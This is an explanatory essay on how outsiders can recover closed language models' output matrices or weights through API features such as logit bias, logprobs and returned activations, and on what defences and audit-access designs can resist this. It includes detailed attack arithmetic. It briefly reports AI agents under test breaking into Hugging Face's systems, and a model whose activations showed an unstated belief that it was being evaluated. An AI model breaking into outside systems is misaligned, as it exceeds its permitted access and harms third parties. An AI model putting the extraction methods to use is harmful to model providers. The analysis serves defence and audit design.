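Some information about the logits would still leak. Carlini and colleagues point out that unrestricted temperature settings could reveal the logits over many queries. At temperature T, the service draws tokens from softmax(z/T). In the four-token example, with logits (2, 0, 1, 1) and a temperature of 2, token 1 has a probability of 0.387 and token 2 has 0.143, so a user would see them about 3,870 and 1,430 times in 10,000 draws. The logarithm of the ratio of these counts is about 1.0. Multiplying it by the temperature gives a difference of 2 between the logits, with a typical error of 0.06. Each further decimal digit takes 100 times as many draws, and most tokens in a real vocabulary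 would hardly ever come up.

### Replacing it with a block-list

Carlini and colleagues also suggest replacing logit bias with a list of tokens the model must not produce. This would keep one of the main uses of logit bias, and they write that it would still prevent their attack.

That is true only if the service calculates logprobs before it applies the bans. Otherwise, banning a token removes its term from the softmax sum and makes every other token slightly more likely. If the top token's logprob rises from y to y′, the banned token's probability was

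p = 1 − exp(y − y′).

In the four-token example, banning token 2 raises token 1's logprob from −0.6265 to −0.5514, from which the formula correctly gives token 2's probability as 0.072. This method is imprecise for unlikely tokens, as is the similar one that lowers a logit by 1, but a provider shouldn't rely on that imprecision as a defence.

### Separating logit bias from logprobs

A milder restriction keeps both options but forbids using them together. OpenAI had done something similar in 2023. Its API could repeat the user's prompt with a logprob for each token, so one query revealed logprobs at many positions. OpenAI stopped customers from combining the echo and logprobs settings but still allowed each separately.

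After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the top logprobs. The bias still influences which token the service picks, but raising a token's logit no longer makes the API return its logprob. Google also changed its API, in ways that Carlini and colleagues describe only as similar to the defences they propose.

The binary-search method still works after OpenAI's change because it doesn't use logprobs. It needs only the token the service returns, which the user can still control with a bias. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack costs about a tenth as much when logprobs and the bias can be used together, so separating them makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

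A provider that separates the two options must also withhold the generated token's logprob unless that token would be among the top ones without the bias. Otherwise, a user could force any token with a bias of 100 and read its unbiased logprob directly.

Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on the inefficiency of binary search and that this protection would not last. Once someone had published a model's subspace, other users would need only about d logits per output, where d is the model's width. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, the best text-only method would then need about 15,000 queries to recover a complete output, instead of 370,000.

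Someone would first have to collect d complete outputs, which takes about 1.5 billion queries at 370,000 per output. The published subspace would also become outdated whenever the provider changed W.

Models that reason before answering are probably harder to attack in this way. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 tells developers to remove the temperature setting from any request that uses reasoning. The answer's logits also depend on the reasoning before it, which can vary between requests, whereas a binary search needs many measurements of the same logits.

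### Which providers still offer these options

Publications from 2025 differ on which API providers returned logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider to do so, and only for a handful of models. But Google had announced logprobs for Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and Zhang and colleagues collected them from Gemini 2.0 models.

Google's two interfaces may explain some of the confusion. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin described an error when requesting logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that this interface did not yet support logprobs.

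Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that users could find any token's logprob with OpenAI's logit bias option, even though OpenAI had stopped the option from affecting the top logprobs. These can both be true because the method they cite, a binary search by Morris and colleagues, works without logprobs.

In late 2026, documentation and customers' reports give this picture:

| Provider and models | Logprobs | Logit bias |
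|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | In the API reference, but support varies by model |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently only with reasoning turned off | Same |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 per position | Unclear |
| Google: newer Gemini models | No, according to customers | Unclear |
| Anthropic | No | No |

In practice, the number of logprobs OpenAI's API returns has varied between models and over time. Customers compared several models in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. GPT-5.1 returned logprobs for up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one, but gave a server error when customers asked for two or more. GPT-5.4 later accepted a request for 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The customers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had restricted the feature deliberately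 or it was broken.

### Limiting queries per prompt

A provider could keep logit bias but limit how often users apply it to the same prompt. If each query returns five logits, a user limited to 200 queries per prompt can collect at most 1,000 logits for each one. The matrix of collected logits then has a rank of at most 1,000, so an attacker can't distinguish between models with widths of 1,000 or more. Choosing different tokens for each prompt doesn't help the attacker, because every prompt still adds at least as many unknowns as equations.

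Carlini and colleagues propose this limit, and by their rank argument it protects models at or above the chosen width, while a narrower model would still reveal its width. They write instead that it protects models at or below the chosen width.

The provider can't tailor the limit to each model. If it allowed just under d logits per prompt, a user could estimate the width d by counting queries until the service refused one. The provider therefore has to choose a limit for other reasons and keep it below the width of every model it wants to protect.

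Someone with several accounts can get around the limit by requesting different logits for the same prompt from each account and combining the answers. To prevent this, the provider would have to count queries from all customers together, which means keeping a record of their prompts. Carlini and colleagues warn that this record creates privacy risks. For example, a customer who found that a prompt's allowance had run out would learn that someone else had sent it. Customers who happened to send the same prompt could also block each other by using up its allowance.

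Ordinary limits on queries per minute only slow the attack down. Carlini and colleagues give 40 million queries as an upper limit for finding GPT-3.5's width. At 1,000 queries a minute per account, that many would take 28 days with one account and less than three days with ten.

### Detecting an attack

The logit bias attack should look unusual in a provider's records, because the attacker sends the same prompt thousands of times while working through the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for such patterns with standard anti-abuse tools. Researchers had already proposed similar detectors for other attacks. For example, Juuti and colleagues (2019) and Pal and colleagues (2021) proposed detectors for model stealing.

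These detectors have a poor record. Carlini and colleagues say that attackers can often defeat them, and cite Feng and colleagues (2023), who concluded that defences based on a user's past queries were not yet secure. Carlini and colleagues did not test a detector against their own attack. An attacker could try to hide the pattern of queries by mixing in ordinary requests or dividing the work among accounts.

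If an API returned full logits, its provider would have almost no way to detect an attack, because the attacker would need only a few outputs and could get them with text that looks like any other customer's traffic.

### Adding noise

Providers can also add random noise to the logits. If they draw new noise for every request, a user can reduce it by sending the same prompt repeatedly and averaging the logits. Averaging over 100 requests reduces the noise to a tenth.

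To stop the user from averaging out the noise, the provider can make it depend only on the prompt, for example by seeding a random number generator with the prompt. Repeating a prompt then returns the same noisy logits, so averaging has no effect. Changing the prompt slightly gives new noise but also changes the true logits, so the user can't treat the two results as measurements of the same logits.

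Carlini and colleagues tested this kind of noise on GPT-2 and on ada and babbage, the two OpenAI models whose output matrices they had recovered. They added Gaussian noise to the logits, recovered each matrix again, and plotted its error against the amount of noise. They measured the error relative to the true matrix for GPT-2 and relative to the matrix recovered without noise for the OpenAI models. They describe a trade-off in which more noise makes extraction harder but the outputs less useful. They call these experiments preliminary and don't recommend a particular amount of noise.

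Noise of 0.1 in a logit typically changes the token's probability, relative to the others, by about 10 percent. Noise of 1 changes it by a factor of about 2.7, which would make the logprobs nearly useless for judging how confident a model is.

Noise fixed for each prompt also doesn't prevent a user from combining logits from many prompts. Suppose the noise is independent between prompts and has a variance of 1 in every direction. With enough prompts, the user measures a variance of about 1 in directions the model never uses, and a higher variance, perhaps 1.5, in the d directions it does use. The number of directions with higher variance is the model's width. This fits Khilar's experiment with noisy logits.

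A provider could add noise only to the logprobs it returns and choose tokens from the original logits, so the generated text would not change. But if the service still accepted a logit bias, an attacker could recover the original logits by binary search on the bias.

Noise is more useful for hiding a model's number format. Zhang and colleagues look for the grid of values that a format allows, and noise about as large as the gaps in that grid would hide it. For BF16 the gaps are only about 0.06 even for logits near 10, so the noise would barely affect most uses of the logprobs.

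### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantizing LLaMA 7B changed neither the width that Carlini and colleagues recovered nor the number of queries they needed, even though storing a model's numbers in fewer bits introduces errors, as adding noise does. They tested the model in 16, 8 and 4 bits.

Quantization is a weak defence, partly because 8-bit and 4-bit quantization generally has little effect on a model's performance, and so probably little effect on its logits. More generally, quantizing W replaces it with a slightly different matrix that still has d columns, and the service uses this same matrix for every prompt.

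Suppose quantization changes the third row of W in the four-token model from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1). The hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 1) then give the logits (2, 0, 1.1, 1) and (1, 3, 2.1, 1), and (2, 1) gives (3, 3, 3.2, 2). The third logit vector is still the sum of the first two, so the rank is still 2. Quantizing the earlier layers changes the hidden states but not their number of entries, so the same argument applies.

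The user recovers, up to G, the quantized W that the service runs. Rounding the returned logprobs would have more effect than quantizing W, because the errors would vary from prompt to prompt, like noise.

### Adding false dimensions

A provider can make a model look wider than it is without retraining it. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768 by adding 256 columns to W, orthogonal to the existing ones, and extending each final hidden state with 256 random numbers. The new columns have to be small enough not to noticeably affect the predictions, but large enough for their singular values to look genuine.

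In the four-token model, the vector (−1, −1, 2, 0) is orthogonal to both columns of W. Suppose the provider adds a hundredth of it as a third column, and the random numbers for three prompts are 1, −2 and 0.5. The logits become

- (1.99, −0.01, 1.02, 1),
- (1.02, 3.02, 1.96, 1), and
- (2.995, 2.995, 3.01, 2).

The third vector is no longer the sum of the first two, so the rank is 3 even though the true width is 2.

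If the service draws new random numbers for each request, a user can find the false directions by repeating a prompt. With random numbers of 1 and −2, the first prompt gives (1.99, −0.01, 1.02, 1) and (2.02, 0.02, 0.96, 1). Their difference, (0.03, 0.03, −0.06, 0), is a multiple of the false column. With 256 false columns, a user needs at least 257 repetitions to find all the false directions and can then remove them from every output. The random numbers should therefore depend only on the prompt, like the noise in the previous defence. Even then, a small change to the prompt would completely change the random numbers but might change the real hidden state only slightly, which could reveal the false dimensions.

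Adding extra columns to W can't make a model look narrower. It does little to protect W, because the recovered space still contains the true subspace. It also slows the final multiplication, by a third for GPT-2 Small.

### Removing the low-rank bottleneck

The attacks on the output matrix W depend on the vocabulary being larger than the model's width. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting W into two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix would turn the hidden state into a vector with more entries than there are tokens in the vocabulary, and the second would turn that vector into logits. The logits could then vary in as many dimensions as there are tokens.

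This would take a great deal of memory and compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the second matrix would have more than 10 billion entries, compared with about 410 million in an ordinary output matrix for a width of 4,096. A shorter intermediate vector would reduce the memory and compute needed, but an attacker could then recover its length and the second matrix up to G, just as they now recover d and W.

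Finlayson and colleagues mention another possibility, models that read and write bytes instead of tokens, such as ByT5. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a model with a width in the thousands has more hidden dimensions than outputs, and an attacker could learn from its logits only that its width is at least about 256. Such models would also avoid some tokenization problems. But the provider would have to train a new model, which Finlayson and colleagues consider the most expensive defence they discuss.

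Yang and colleagues removed the bottleneck from their own model in 2017 to improve its predictions, but this may be only a weak second reason to accept that drawback. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) proved that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens, which matter most when a model generates text. Their tests on random and trained matrices supported this.

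In the four-token model, the bottleneck prevents token 3 from ever being the most likely token. A width in the thousands is much less restrictive, and Basri and Jacobs question whether the bottleneck significantly limits language models. If they are right, providers would be removing it mainly for secrecy, and removing logit bias provides much the same secrecy at far lower cost.

### The case for leaving the leak open

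Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers don't need to close the leak. Knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor recover its other parameters or improve their own model. Complete outputs help people train imitations and reconstruct hidden prompts, but people could already do both, and the new methods only made them cheaper. Customers also gain a way to check whether a provider has changed a model without telling them.

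Carlini and colleagues, who worked with the providers to close the leak, saw no immediate practical consequences of someone learning the output matrix. They left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation does.

Without logprobs, customers have few ways to notice a change. OpenAI's API reference lists a fingerprint that identifies the system configuration behind each answer, but marks it as deprecated. Customers would also have to trust the provider to report it correctly.

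Logprobs let outsiders audit an API. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, earlier auditing methods cost too much to run regularly on many services. The paper's method requests a single output token and applies a statistical test to each token's average logprob. It averages them because logprobs often vary slightly between identical requests.

This kind of check doesn't need logit bias. A provider can return the top few logprobs, calculated without any bias, so that customers can detect changes but can't recover W·G. Customers would lose only the more detailed tests based on the model's image. Auditing is therefore a stronger argument for keeping logprobs than for letting users combine them with logit bias.

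Returning logprobs has also become more harmful since 2024, because the method of Nazir and colleagues reconstructs hidden prompts from them far more reliably than earlier methods did. Providers whose customers rely on hidden prompts therefore have reason to be cautious. OpenAI returns no logprobs for GPT-6 Astra, so customers have to judge from its text whether the model has changed.

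## Can a provider give researchers activations and keep the weights?

A research service can keep a model on its own computers, run a researcher's experiment there and send back only the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with a US supercomputing centre, works this way. But NDIF hosts models whose weights are public, so it has never had to keep them secret from its users.

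### Running the experiment where the model is

NDIF's users write their experiments with NNsight, a free extension of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. As Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NNsight and NDIF*, NNsight turns the user's code into a graph of operations and marks where each one connects to the model. NDIF's servers carry out these operations while running the model, then return only the values the user chose to save. In one example, the user sets three neurons of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 10, which makes it complete "The truth is the" with the opposite word, and saves only the output.

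NDIF is meant to save researchers the cost of running large models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, although much better open models existed.

NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and versions of DeepSeek-R1. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also shows OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator. The service is free and, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, open to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator.

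Each NDIF experiment works on a copy of the parameters, so it can't change the model for anyone else, but the copy contains the same numbers as the original. The project's web page, also titled *NNsight and NDIF*, lists parameters among the things NNsight gives access to. A company using the same software for a closed model would have to block that access and decide which activations users could save. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that companies could feasibly do this while keeping their parameters secret. But if users could save the inputs and outputs of each matrix, they could find the weights by least squares.

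### Outsiders and closed models in 2025 and 2026

No company appears to have announced a service that gives researchers a closed model's activations but not its weights. The closest arrangements bring outsiders into the company. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written and could not query the main model involved. METR's 91-page report does not contain the word "activation".

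In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). It also named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator". Embedded evaluators can observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This might include reading activations, but Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access are not settled. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that sets conditions for placing evaluators in both companies.

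### Two proposals for outside access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "de facto white-box" access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with this access can run any process on a model, including calculating gradients, changing activations and fine-tuning, but can't copy the parameters.

This definition sets a goal but gives no method for reaching it. Someone who can run any process and see the result can run one that reveals the weights. For example, Casper and colleagues note that a service might let auditors reconstruct parameters if it returned the products of weights and the activations they multiply. If an activation is 0.5 and the product is 0.35, the weight is 0.7. They describe designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure API as an open area of research. They also note that providers needn't protect every weight, because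 sharing a small subset is unlikely to pose a significant security risk.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The levels also cover what the developer tells evaluators about the model, but the risk of theft comes mainly from access to the model itself.

| Level | Access to the model | When it might be suitable | Risk of theft, according to Charnock and colleagues |
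|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs | Minor updates, low-risk models | Low |
| AL2 | Also logprobs, logits, some activations, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Significant jumps in capability | Could reveal the model's width and size |
| AL3 | Also all activations and gradients, the power to change internal states, and more flexible fine-tuning | Step changes in capability, or when deployment depends on the evaluation | Could reveal parameters, embedding layers or even weights |

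The table probably understates the risk of AL2. Least squares requires only reading activations, so AL2 could expose whole matrices if "some activations" included the inputs and outputs of those matrices. The risk depends on which activations the service returns, and the level's name doesn't specify that.

The evidence for the AL3 warning is also indirect. Charnock and colleagues cite papers by Milli and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues, and Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues. Only Milli and colleagues used internal information to recover parameters, and they did so for small ReLU networks. The other two groups recovered a model's last layer from its outputs. The warning is reasonable, but none of the three groups measured how much a large language model's activations reveal about its parameters.

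### Adding noise to activations

No published experiment appears to have tested noise as a defence for a large model's activations. The estimates below are rough and come from standard statistics, not from the papers.

Take a matrix with 4,096 inputs, whose weights are typically about 0.02 in size. Suppose the inputs vary independently and have an average square of 1. The outputs are then typically about √4,096 × 0.02 = 1.28. The provider returns the inputs exactly but adds random noise of 0.128, a tenth of the typical output, to each output. If σ is the size of the noise, n the number of token positions and d the number of inputs, least squares finds each weight with a typical error of about

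σ / √(n − d).

| Positions | Typical error in a weight | Error relative to a typical weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 0.0004 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00013 | 0.6% |

A user can get a million positions from a thousand prompts of a thousand tokens each. To make that user's error as large as a typical weight, the provider would need to add noise of about 20, which is 16 times the size of the outputs. As with logits, the user can still average out the noise if it depends on the prompt.

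Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. If they vary a tenth as much in one direction as in the others, the error in the weights along that direction is ten times as large. An error in that direction affects the copy's behaviour less, at least on similar text, because the inputs vary little along it.

Noise on the inputs biases the estimated weights. Suppose a layer simply doubles a number. The true inputs have a variance of 1, but the service adds noise with a variance of 0.25 before returning them, so the returned inputs have a variance of 1.25. Least squares divides the covariance of inputs and outputs, which is still 2, by this larger variance and gives a weight of 1.6 instead of 2. More data reduces the uncertainty around 1.6 but doesn't correct the error.

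A user who knows how much noise the service adds can remove this bias by subtracting 0.25 from the measured variance. For a whole matrix M, with the noisy inputs in the columns of X, the outputs in the columns of Y, and noise of variance τ², the corrected estimate is

M = Y Xᵀ(X Xᵀ − nτ² I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. A provider could keep τ² secret, but normalization may reveal it. RMSNorm, before its learned scales, gives every vector an average square of exactly 1. If the returned vectors have an average square of 1.25, the variance of the noise must be 0.25.

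The correction works poorly in directions where the inputs barely vary. With a true variance of 0.01 and the same noise, least squares recovers only about 4 percent of the true weight. The user must multiply the estimate by 26, which also multiplies its random error by 26. Noise on the inputs is therefore a better defence than noise on the outputs, but only if users can't edit activations, because a user who can overwrite a layer's input knows it exactly.

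Adding noise to the activations hinders researchers as well as anyone trying to steal the weights. Both groups can average the noise away over many positions, so it most hinders someone studying a single answer.

### Rounding the activations

Rounding acts much like noise. If a service rounds to the nearest multiple of s, the errors spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2 and have a variance of s²/12. For one decimal place, s is 0.1 and the typical error is 0.029, less than a quarter of the noise in the table.

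Rounding the example's outputs to whole numbers would turn about three quarters of them into −1, 0 or 1. The typical error would be 0.29, so a user could still recover the weights to within about 1.4 percent from a million positions. If the provider returned only the sign of each output, the sign would still show which side of a plane the input lies on. A user could fit a classifier to enough signs to find the direction of each row of the matrix, though not its length.

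The copied weights don't have to be perfect, because a little further training can repair most of the damage, as it did for the GPT-2 that Li and colleagues recovered.

### Counting returned values

Limiting the number of queries does little to protect a service that returns activations. In the earlier calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model, the hidden states from 107 prompts contained as many numbers as the model has weights. At 16 bits per number, that is 1.3 gigabytes per prompt. A user limited to 100 queries a day could collect all of these hidden states by the second day.

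A better limit is one on the amount of data that leaves the service. Bau (2024), one of NDIF's developers, proposed this for closed models in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, along with contracts that forbid extracting weights. Researchers who do their analysis on the server need to download very little, so the provider could set the limit low enough that stealing a very large model would use up all users' combined allowance for months or years.

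Bau was thinking of someone copying the weights out, but the limit works equally well against someone calculating them from activations, because nobody can learn more bits about the weights than they receive. The 70-billion-parameter model occupies 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. If the service sends out at most 1 gigabyte a day to all users together, recovering the whole model would take at least 140 days. A model with a trillion parameters would take about five and a half years.

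A thief satisfied with 4 bits per weight would need a quarter of that time. Someone who already knew most of the weights would need even less, for example if the closed model were a lightly fine-tuned version of a public one. The limit must also cover the total released across all accounts over the whole time the company uses the model.

A limit on data doesn't protect every part of the model. An attention matrix with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has 67 million weights. Recovering it by least squares requires the inputs and outputs at 8,192 positions, which is 134 million numbers, or about 270 megabytes. If the service returned those values, a user could recover several such matrices within the daily data limit.

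Legitimate research varies widely in how much data it needs. A researcher training a simple classifier on 10,000 hidden states from one layer would download about 160 megabytes. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states into recognizable features, are often trained on billions of positions. A billion hidden states of width 8,192 take up 16 terabytes, more than 100 times as much as the weights, so the researcher would have to train the autoencoder on the provider's servers. NNsight can already run training loops remotely.

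### Rotating the hidden states

A provider could also apply the same secret rotation to every hidden state before returning it. In the four-token model, a quarter turn changes the hidden state (1, 0) into (0, 1), and (1, 1) into (−1, 1). The logits stay (2, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 2, 1). A user who solves for the output matrix from these values gets the rows (1, 2), (−3, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1), which are the true rows rotated by the same quarter turn.

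None of these rows matches the real matrix, but together with the rotated hidden states they produce exactly the right logits. Rotating a whole model leaves its outputs unchanged, so a secret rotation hides the original coordinates but doesn't stop anyone from copying the model's function.

A new rotation for each request would stop a user from directly pooling data from different prompts, but one long prompt can supply enough token positions to recover a matrix. A new rotation for every token position would hide everything about a hidden state except its length, which would make the data useless for research too.

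The provider can't rotate the values of an MLP's neurons without changing what the MLP computes, because the nonlinear function acts on each value separately. It could only rearrange the values or flip some of their signs. A thief doesn't need to undo a fixed rearrangement, and Li and colleagues defeated a rearrangement that changed with every query.

Applying a fixed rotation to the activations does little harm to research, because classifiers and added vectors work in any coordinates as long as the researcher always uses the same ones.

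### A disguise that failed

TaylorMLP, a 2024 scheme, shows how easily such a disguise can fail. It was meant to let people run a language model on their own computers without learning all of its weights. This version ran more slowly, typically by a factor of up to eight, so users still had a reason to pay for the original.

The scheme hides the second matrix of each MLP. For a neuron with output weight w and activation function f, the developer publishes a series of numbers such as w · f(u) and w · f′(u) instead of w and the neuron's bias. Here u combines the bias with a known reference value, and f′ is the slope of f. With enough of these numbers, a user can approximate the neuron's output for inputs near the reference value.

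*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) broke the scheme by dividing one published number by another. Suppose f is SiLU, w is 3 and u is 1. The two published numbers are then 2.193 and 2.783. Their ratio is 0.788, which depends only on u because w cancels. Only u = 1 gives this ratio, so the user can divide 2.193 by SiLU(1), which is 0.731, to get w = 3.

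In tests on six OPT and Llama 2 models, this method recovered between 99.76 and 100 percent of the hidden weights to within 1 percent of their true values. Recovering the weights of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and cost an estimated $0.22. The few failures came from rounding errors on unusual weights.

TaylorMLP's developers tested their scheme's accuracy and speed, but they didn't define security precisely or prove that the scheme provided it. Yang, Tang and colleagues recommend proving that breaking a scheme requires solving a problem widely believed to be hard. They also want people to attack a scheme before anyone relies on it, because implementations can differ from the theory. A developer can't take back a model that has already been released in a broken format.

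TaylorMLP disguised weights, not activations, so its failure doesn't prove that every disguise for activations will fail. But it published several numbers for each secret weight, and a service that returned unlimited activations would do the same.

### Returning less

A provider can also return only what a particular kind of research needs. Much research on activations uses probes, which are small classifiers that test for a concept in the activations, often by measuring how far a hidden state extends in one direction.

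| What leaves the provider | Research it permits | Research it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over many prompts | Comparing how the model represents two groups of texts | Studying one surprising answer |
| Probe scores | Monitoring known concepts, testing whether the model distinguishes two cases | Finding concepts nobody has thought to look for |
| Hidden states from one layer | Training probes, looking for new features at that depth | Tracing a calculation from layer to layer |
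| Written descriptions of activations | Looking for unexpected content | Exact measurements |
| Results that staff have reviewed | Almost any experiment, including gradients and fine-tuning | Quick trial and error |
| Only notes, after work on the premises | Everything, including inspecting the weights | Large-scale participation, easy replication by others |

Averages can leak weights because averaging preserves linear relations. In the four-token model, the average of the hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 1) is (1, 0.5), and the average of their logits is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1). The output matrix maps the average hidden state to the average logits, so a user with d independent pairs of averages can solve for the matrix just as they could with d positions. Least squares needs only two sums over all positions, Z Hᵀ and H Hᵀ, so a provider that returned both would reveal the matrix even if it returned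 no individual activations.

Probe scores can leak hidden states, because a user who can choose any probe can read out a hidden state one entry at a time. The provider therefore has to limit how many probes a user applies to the same position, or return only a summary of the results. A summary is enough for some audits. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to treat the two differently, so the auditor needs to see only the classifier's accuracy.

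Hidden states from one layer don't give a user both the input and the output of any matrix, so ordinary least squares can't recover the weights. The provider has to choose the same layer for everyone, because researchers with neighbouring layers could pool their data. Researchers who did this would still have to fit a whole layer, a nonlinear problem.

**Written descriptions** of activations became possible with a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model, and found cases where its activations represented a belief that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this.

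A description of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains at most about 1,700 bits, while a hidden state of width 8,192 contains about 131,000 at 16 bits per number. But the provider would have to run both language models itself, because they start as copies of the model under study and releasing either one would reveal something close to the original weights. The training also doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and outsiders who saw only the text couldn't compare it with the activations.

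**Review by staff** allows more varied experiments. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors get complete access to a mock version of the model, write their tests on it, and submit the code for the provider to run on the real one. A reviewer can refuse code that returns a weight matrix, but weights hidden in the last digits of innocent-looking results are much harder to notice, so the provider still needs to limit the size of the output. A chart with 1,000 points at 16 bits each can hide at most 2 kilobytes.

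**Work on the premises** is the only design in the table that lets researchers inspect parameters directly. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists parameter inspection in its taxonomy of research access, alongside inspecting activations and attention patterns. Casper and colleagues compare working on the premises to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Being on the premises doesn't guarantee access, however. METR and Redwood Research couldn't query the main model when they were at OpenAI.

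### Is the risk a good reason to refuse?

A provider can argue against returning activations on the grounds that it could never take them back. Bau makes the same point about open models, which a developer can't recall after people have copied them. Users could store activations until someone found a better way to calculate the weights. Hidden states between layers look fairly safe to return today, but nobody has proved that fitting a layer is hard for real models.

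The provider can also question how much outsiders would gain. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should get at least black-box access, but that they often don't need full access to everything involved in building a model. Black-box tests don't expose proprietary technology, and auditors can reuse them after the developer changes the model. Cen and Alur don't consider black-box access sufficient for every audit, and they would treat an audit as a statistical test to work out how much more access the auditor needs.

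Interpretability methods also have limits. Henry, who wants investigators to read models' internals, quotes a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours".

Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.6 are evidence that activations can nevertheless be worth reading. An evaluator who saw only the model's text could easily have missed an unstated belief that might have affected how the model behaved in the tests.

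Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the risk to about the level that companies already accept. Developers trust their own employees with sensitive information under confidentiality agreements, even though competitors regularly try to recruit those employees. Financial auditors work under similar agreements and under rules against conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts, records of what each evaluator does, and access only to what the task requires.

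The comparison with employees is most convincing for a few named auditors on the provider's premises. It is weaker for an API with hundreds of users, because a contract doesn't bind an intruder who has stolen a researcher's password. Identity checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts, but they don't stop an intruder from using a stolen one. A limit on outgoing data restricts the damage in both cases, and it doesn't rely on anyone's honesty or on the difficulty of a mathematical problem.

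The risk is therefore a good reason not to offer a closed model on NDIF's current terms, which let users save almost any internal value. It is a much weaker reason to refuse identified researchers a few gigabytes of hidden states from one layer, or the results of an analysis run on the provider's own servers. A provider that decides alone which requests are too risky could also turn down those that might embarrass it, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which the developer can object to a specific request and have the dispute adjudicated.
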